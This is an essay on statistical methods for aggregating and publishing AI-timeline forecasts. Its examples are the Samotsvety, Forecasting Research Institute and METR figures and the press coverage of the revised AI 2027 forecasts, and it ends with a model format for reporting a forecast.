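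The means nearly agree because Samotsvety took the geometric mean of calendar years. The number 2250 is only 8% larger than 2075, but ratios of calendar years are meaningless because calendar years, like degrees Celsius, have an arbitrary zero.

In a comment on the forum version of *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Misha_Yagudin, JonathanMann and NunoSempere, 2023), EdoArad argued for merging the forecasts of years until arrival instead. He suggested that a forecaster is about as likely to be wrong by a factor of two in one direction as in the other, so her uncertainty about the waiting time should look roughly lognormal. That would justify taking the geometric mean of the waiting times. He added that the argument doesn't extend to the probabilities.

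He also noticed that the group's average probabilities rose almost in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the waiting time. His fitted line was

P(AGI by year y) = log₁₀(y − 2022)/2 − 0.15,

so each tenfold increase in the wait adds 50 percentage points. He acknowledged that a straight line can't be right everywhere, since probabilities stop at 0 and 1.

Another commenter, David Atkinson, fitted a distribution to each forecaster's answers and merged the distributions with the geometric mean of odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The table adds the geometric mean of years from 2023 and the median, both calculated from the eight published forecasts.

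| Method | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the dates | 2041 | 2164 |
| Geometric mean of calendar years | 2041 | 2163 |
| Geometric mean of years from 2023 | 2040 | 2143 |
| EdoArad's fitted line | 2042 | 2148 |
| Atkinson's merged distributions | 2043 | 2104 |
| Median of the dates | 2038 | Between 2200 and 2250 |

EdoArad's proposal therefore makes little difference to the 50% year and moves the 90% year forward by two decades. It uses the geometric mean better than Samotsvety's does, but it still has problems. The waiting time depends on the day you start counting. If you measure the same eight dates from 2033 instead of 2023, the merged 50% year moves from 2040 to 2038, although no forecaster has changed a date.

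The more serious problem is that two of the eight forecasters gave no 90% year. They gave AGI an 80% to 90% chance of ever arriving, because a catastrophe might come first. The first three 90% years in the table leave these two forecasters out, which makes the group look surer than it was. The median in the last row counts their answers as later than all the others, so its 90% year is much later.

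Atkinson's method has a similar weakness, because the gamma-family distributions he fitted give no probability to AGI never arriving. His merged forecast gives an 89% chance of AGI by 2100, higher than six of the eight forecasters gave. His 50% year has circulated more widely because he calculated it while updating a literature review for Epoch AI, and that review lists Samotsvety's median as 2043.

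### Averaging the odds

Some people favour the geometric mean of odds. Samotsvety (2022) dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and merged the rest this way. In the 2023 forecasts, the choice hardly changes the chance of AGI by 2100, which is 82% by this method and 81% by plain averaging.

The choice of average matters more for small probabilities. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, gives the example of one expert who puts the chance of an event at 10% and another who puts it at 1%. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 3.2%, while the plain average of their probabilities is 5.5%. The post argues that you should use the plain average if you have no idea which expert to trust, because a half chance that the answer is 10% and a half chance that it is 1% normally combine to make 5.5%.

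Suppose the second expert says one in a billion instead. The average falls only to 5%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to about 0.001%. The two methods would lead to opposite decisions about whether to pay for a safeguard. The geometric mean is better if the second expert knows something that rules the event out, but dangerous if she is merely overconfident. Averaging the probabilities is safer for calculating an expected loss, because it gives the average of the experts' own expected losses.

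### What forecasting organisations publish

On questions about quantities and dates, Metaculus averages its users' probability distributions, giving more weight to recent forecasts, and displays the median of the combined distribution. The Forecasting Research Institute instead mostly reports the median of its panellists' answers.

The median of the forecasters' medians can differ from the median of their averaged distribution. Suppose three forecasters have medians of 1e27 FLOP and two have medians of 1e30, all with a spread of half an order of magnitude. The median of their medians is 1e27, while the median of their averaged distribution is 3e27. The averaged distribution also gives a 39% chance of more than 1e29 FLOP, which readers could not infer from either median.

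The Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public also uses averages for some questions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from April and May, the panellists gave probabilities that AI would reach each level of a "Technological Richter Scale" by 2040. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Experts on average gave level 8 a 35% chance. This is an average of probabilities, not of levels, so it is safe whatever scale the levels use.

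The institute also reports that the experts' mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. But the levels are ordinal, so this mean depends on how they are numbered. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%, which is more reliable evidence of the change.

### The 2026 time-horizon survey

Respondents to the same survey forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April.

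The experts' forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months. If the record instead doubled every 131 days, in line with METR's trend since 2023, it would reach 5.8 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Most of the rise the experts forecast had therefore already happened, with more than seven months to go.

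The medians now look too low, though this is an inference. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that METR's November update found recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, able to finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with that length doubling every 3.6 months. If the working-week figure is for METR's usual 50% success rate, the 80% horizon is much shorter. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, and the same ratio applied to a 40-hour week gives 4 hours, which would be just above all three medians. However, Kinniment and colleagues had by then changed the set of tasks, so the answer may depend on which version the institute uses.

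### What a median of medians leaves out

The figure of 3.4 hours doesn't show how sure each expert was or how much the experts disagreed. They could all have answered between 3 and 4 hours, or nearly half could have said 20 hours.

Medians of separate questions may not fit together either. The survey also asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours, and the experts' median answer was 2030. Together with their median of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, this implies that the horizon will double only about once every three years, after doubling every few months. Some experts may expect such a sudden slowdown, but the two medians can come from different people, and perhaps nobody on the panel holds both views.

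The experts' forecast of AGI has a similar gap. Their median chance that most panellists will agree that AGI exists before 2100 was 80%. Assuming that this happens, their median year was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. A single forecaster with those beliefs would have an overall median of about 2057. The panel's overall median could be earlier or later, because the experts who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

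Changes in a group's forecast over time are also hard to interpret. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) follows individual forecasters because a shift in the group's number may not reflect how any individual's forecast changed. For example, a median can move because new people joined the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute guarded against this in its Richter-scale comparison by using only the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both times.

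Summaries like these have caused disputes. The institute reported in February that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark on its ForecastBench test by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) replied that the full report told "a very different story". Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but a median year does leave out the reasons and doubts that the panellists wrote down. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected to the test itself because it compares a single AI model's forecast with the median of a crowd. Merging usually cancels some individual errors, which gives the crowd an advantage over any single forecaster.

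### Wild answers and informed outliers

The best argument for the median is that careless answers can't move it far. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. On RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, some predicted scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.82, apparently unaware that there was a maximum. The median forecast was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

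The median did worse where a quantity could grow by a large factor. The forecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Many had extended a trend of doubling or tripling each year, and the survey had given them an outdated starting figure. A median protects against a few people's mistakes but not against one that most people share, and anyone who had foreseen the faster growth would have counted as an outlier.

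Taking the median of forecasters' answers can discard useful information as well as errors. Suppose nine forecasters have medians of 1e29 FLOP and a tenth, who knows about an unannounced project, has a median of 1e31. The median of these ten answers is 1e29, and it would still be 1e29 if she had typed 1e40 by accident. The geometric mean would be 1.6e29 with her real answer and 1.3e30 with the typo.

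Averaging the probabilities works better in both cases. If all ten forecasts have a spread of half an order of magnitude, her forecast raises the probability of more than 1e30 FLOP from 2% to 12%, as would the typing error. One forecaster in ten can change the probability of exceeding any threshold by at most ten percentage points. The mean of the merged distribution has no such limit, as the monkeypox forecasts showed, and the typing error would raise it to about 2e39 FLOP.

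Another way to keep the informed outlier is to give more weight to forecasters with good records. Cooke also tested weights based on the experts' accuracy and informativeness on questions with known answers. These weights gave the best combined score in 40 of his 49 studies, although he used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. People who forecast AI now have some short-range questions that could be used to set such weights. But in the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later, so weights based on that year's results would hardly favour either group.

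## What should a published summary say?

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, had pushed his forecast back by years. The Guardian's article, which also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". According to Antena 3's Romanian summary of the article, *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, he moved his forecast for AI that can write code entirely on its own from 2027 to the early 2030s. His new forecast for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, was 2034.

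Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, but these dates can't show by how much. The AI Futures Project explained in a correction that month that 2027 was the year its authors had considered most likely, while the new dates came from running a new model with every parameter at its median. By default, the project's website showed the parameters of Kokotajlo's co-author, Eli Lifland, and labelled them as Lifland's. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all treated the old and new dates as comparable and attributed Lifland's parameters to Kokotajlo. The Post also compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median.

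The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame, admitting that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, so a reporter who wanted to compare the same statistic in both forecasts would have had to search for the numbers. It then made Kokotajlo's parameters the default. It also wrote to each publication, but received only one reply, which denied any error.

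The correction lists both men's median dates for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table is an inference from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which both medians moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
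| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Between the scenario and the newspaper articles, Kokotajlo's median therefore moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Their most likely year moved less. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview recorded before the April update, Lifland said it was around 2028 or 2029 for both of them. A reader who compared 2027 with 2034 would have seen a seven-year delay, but no one's forecast had changed by that amount.

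In November 2025, Kokotajlo described his view as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Some commentators took the later median to mean that the early dates had been ruled out. Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, concluded that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term. That may prove right, but Kokotajlo's distribution in early 2026 still gave a 28% chance of AGI by the end of that term.

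A year later the date moved back. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. On that evidence, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, would likely arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, so outsiders can't check it.

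Within about a year, the public heard that the 2027 scenario was postponed and then that it was happening after all. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AGI in early 2026 ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, and every median he has held since late 2020 falls inside it. If newspapers had printed that interval, neither change would have looked like a reversal. However, a wide interval doesn't guarantee that a forecast will allow for what happens next. Even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast, made less than three months before the November update, gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group now infers from METR's report.

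### Setting a scenario in the most likely year

Some readers think the trouble began with the choice of year. In an online discussion of the forecasts, one asked why the story was set in 2027 when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. He would have set it in 2029 or 2030, and he found it slightly disingenuous to choose the most likely year.

One of the scenario's authors answered that using the most likely year is acceptable if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about it. The choice of year was also less deliberate than the question implied, because Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing, and by the time he changed it, moving the nearly finished story would have taken a lot of work.

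Another participant compared the scenario to a project plan. Someone may expect a project to take six months but list steps that add up to four, leaving two months for delays she can't yet name. A story is built from named steps, so it follows the four-month version. The first reader replied that this makes 2027 a forecast of what happens if nothing goes wrong. He also worried that once 2027 had passed uneventfully, the public would dismiss the authors and miss their point. The opposing view was that people deserve a warning about a grave risk that could arrive early, even if it probably won't.

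Lifland described a related problem in the AXRP interview. A writer who picks the most likely event at every step ends up with a story that is too uneventful, and the story as a whole can be unlikely. For example, if something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 67%.

Setting the story in 2027, the modal year, seems reasonable, but AI 2027 also has the year in its title, where nothing marks it as a mode. Lifland says the name contributed to readers focusing on the date more than the team had anticipated. A mode is also a poor choice for a headline because the same forecast can have a different mode on a different scale.

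### Ord's case for a range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 against summarising a forecast of transformative AI as a single year. Well-informed people disagree by decades, so a narrow forecast implies that most of them have almost no chance of being right. Even the forecasters publicly known for a single date don't hold narrow forecasts themselves.

Ord's main example was Kokotajlo's distribution, which peaked in 2028 even though Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of AGI by then. The median was 2030, four years away, and people told "four years" would probably take it to mean "between three and five". Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that AGI would arrive within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25. Ord thought that if someone explained the whole curve to a clever policymaker, she would conclude that the forecaster had no idea when AGI would arrive. He granted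 that this understates how informative the curve is, but considered it a better summary than "four years". He added that most people treat a named year as a deadline after which they may complain.

He also divided the same forecast by presidential term. It gave 28% to the current term, 35% to the next and 13% to the one after that, leaving 24% for later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would be unprepared in nearly two-thirds of cases. Ord's own median was 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. He thought this wide range made slow projects more worthwhile than people assume. On his forecast, a book that takes five years to have an effect has a one-in-five chance of coming too late, so it keeps 80% of its expected value.

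A researcher who largely accepted this still thought that most people should plan for early arrival, because it is riskier and work aimed at it does more good. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years. His argument is compatible with publishing a range, because a planner needs to know the probabilities of the early years before she can give them extra weight for what is at stake.

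Another reader objected to Ord's milestone, which was AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that was doubling the rate of technological progress. People may argue for years about whether that has happened. Ord replied that precise definitions have drawbacks too. If the milestone is replacing 99% of remote jobs, the date may depend on the last few jobs that law or custom reserves for people, and those jobs hardly matter for safety. A forecaster who wants her forecast scored still needs a precise milestone, but she can say separately how it relates to the vague one she cares about.

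### Readers who do not think in distributions

In that discussion, someone asked what to tell friends who want to know when AI will transform the world. Most of them wouldn't follow a probability distribution, and they had found his answer, "it could well be between 2030 and 2040", uselessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out that it will happen before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

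A third participant proposed publishing either three numbers (the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles) or five (adding the 5th and 95th). American universities publish the range of admission-test scores for the middle half of their students, and school-leavers and their parents seem to understand it. The questioner doubted this would work for his friends and guessed that three numbers would confuse over 90% of people. The two moved towards giving only the 25th and 75th percentiles.

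Ord's sentence is easy to follow, but "can't rule out" could describe a chance of 1% or 30%. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's correction recommended using such words consistently, which would help if the writer also published what each one meant. Ord's breakdown by presidential term may be the best model for a general audience. Readers don't need to know about percentiles to understand "About a one-in-four chance by January 2029, and about the same chance that it takes until after 2036 or never happens", and neither half looks like a prediction of a particular year.

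### Forecasts that depend on an "if"

A published summary should state any condition attached to a forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the experts' median year of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave a median probability of 80%. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" would omit that assumption.

For a single forecaster, restoring it is simple. Her overall chance of AGI by 2050 is the chance that it arrives before 2100 multiplied by the chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does:

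0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of arrival before 2100 and, conditional on that, a median year of 2050. Her overall chance of arrival by 2050 is 40%, so her overall median is later than 2050. It is the date by which her conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). If her chance of arrival before 2100 were 30%, she would have no overall median before 2100, although her conditional median could still be 2050. Readers can't distinguish these two forecasts by the conditional median alone.

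For a panel, multiplying the 80% by the 50% gives only an approximate result, because they are medians of separate answers. Suppose three panellists put the chance of arrival at 95%, 80% and 60%, and the chance of arrival by 2050, if it happens at all, at 50%, 90% and 20% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in the survey, and their product is 40%. But the panellists' overall chances of arrival by 2050 are 48%, 72% and 12%, with a median of 48%. If the first and third panellists swapped their second answers, the published medians would stay the same, but the median overall chance would be 30%. An organiser can avoid the problem by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

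The AI Futures Project attaches conditions to its forecasts too. In August, the group described the forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) as conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. In November, Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, while calling for one. Their title states that the "intelligence explosion" looks set for 2027 after all, without mentioning this assumption. The assumption could change whether a milestone is more likely than not. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone in 2027 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown. Her overall chance for the milestone is 45%.

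Readers also subtract one published median from another to estimate the time between two milestones. Lifland told AXRP that his medians for an AI that automates coding and for AGI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. The time until automated coding and the time from then until AGI both have long tails, so subtracting the medians overstates the typical time between the two. If readers will care about that time, the forecaster needs to publish a separate estimate of it.

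### How people read logarithmic charts

A chart can show the whole forecast, but a chart of training compute almost has to use a log axis, which many people misread. In *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018) surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America, 623 of whom finished, and randomly assigned them graphs with either two linear axes or two logarithmic ones. On the overall measure, 93% interpreted the linear graphs correctly, while 56% did so for the logarithmic ones. On one item, the shares were 86% and 9%. These ecologists' own journals use log axes, which appeared in 22% of the papers in *Ecology* in 2015.

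The general public also misreads logarithmic scales. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 US residents the same death figures on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. Asked which of two weeks had more deaths, 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. The logarithmic group also made less accurate predictions. This experiment is the closer match for charts of compute, which normally have a log scale only on the vertical axis.

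Many readers misjudge large numbers even without a chart. Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013), in *Estimating Large Numbers*, asked American adults to place numbers on a line. About half spaced them correctly, but nearly all the others put a million roughly halfway between a thousand and a billion, when it belongs about a thousandth of the way along. Readers who make this mistake may think 1e27, 1e28 and 1e29 are evenly spaced.

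A linear axis doesn't work for the training-run forecast. If the forecaster drew her median of 1e29 FLOP as a bar 10 centimetres tall, the bar for GPT-4's 2e25 would be 0.02 millimetres tall. To fit her 95th percentile on the page, she would have to shrink the median's bar to about 2 millimetres.

A log axis fits everything, but the distances can mislead readers, as Romano and colleagues found. The step from GPT-4 to 1e27 FLOP looks almost as big as the step from 1e27 to 1e29, although the second adds about 100 times as many FLOP. The upper and lower halves of her 90% interval look equal, but the upper half covers 44 times as many FLOP. She can write "10 times more" beside the gridlines and label important points with ratios, such as "5,000 times GPT-4". She should also mark points instead of drawing bars, because a log axis has no zero, so a bar's height would depend on where she cuts the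 axis. For readers who only need to know about one threshold, a sentence giving the chance of passing it is safer than any chart.

### A model entry

The training-run forecaster could publish her forecast like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Computation used in the largest AI training run completed by the end of 2030 |
| Unit | FLOP |
| Median | 1e29, about 5,000 times GPT-4 |
| 5th percentile | 2.3e27, about 115 times GPT-4 |
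| 95th percentile | 4.4e30, about 220,000 times GPT-4 |
| Chance of more than 1e30 FLOP | 16% |
| Conditions | None; the forecast allows for pauses, new laws and chip shortages |
| Source for the outcome | Epoch AI's estimate at the end of 2031 |
| Mean, for calculating totals only | 1.4e30 with a lognormal tail; 5.5e29 if runs above 1e31 are impossible |

The entry uses the word "median" because readers could take "best guess" or "central estimate" for a mean or a mode. The threshold for the exceedance probability should be one that somebody will act on, such as a regulator's reporting limit. A summary for several audiences can include several thresholds.

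The last row is only for readers who are adding up many companies' runs, or the electricity to power them. If she prints only the 1.4e30, some readers will mistake it for the size of the run she expects.

When she revises the forecast, she should print the old and new values of every row together, along with any change in the conditions. A reporter could then find the old median as easily as the new one.

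Where there is no room for a table, she can write the forecast as 1e29 ×/÷ 10 FLOP, read as "1e29, times or divided by 10". Limpert and Stahel favour this kind of notation over the usual plus-or-minus sign. The factor, here 10, is the standard deviation on the log scale, converted back to ordinary units. For a lognormal, dividing and multiplying the median by the factor gives the 68% range. Using the square of the factor instead gives the range for about 95%, here 1e27 to 1e31.

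She also has to say which interval the factor describes, because other writers use it for a 90% interval, which would make her forecast 1e29 ×/÷ 44. A reader who mistook her factor of 10 for a 90% interval would expect the result to fall outside it one time in ten, but she expects that to happen almost a third of the time.

A single factor can describe both ends of an interval only if the forecast is symmetrical on the log scale. METR's 71-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol needs two factors, "divided by 5.5, times 160". Ord's forecast also needs two. His median wait was about 12 years, and his interval runs from that number divided by 4 to that number multiplied by 8. These factors apply to the wait from the day he made the forecast, not to the year 2038.
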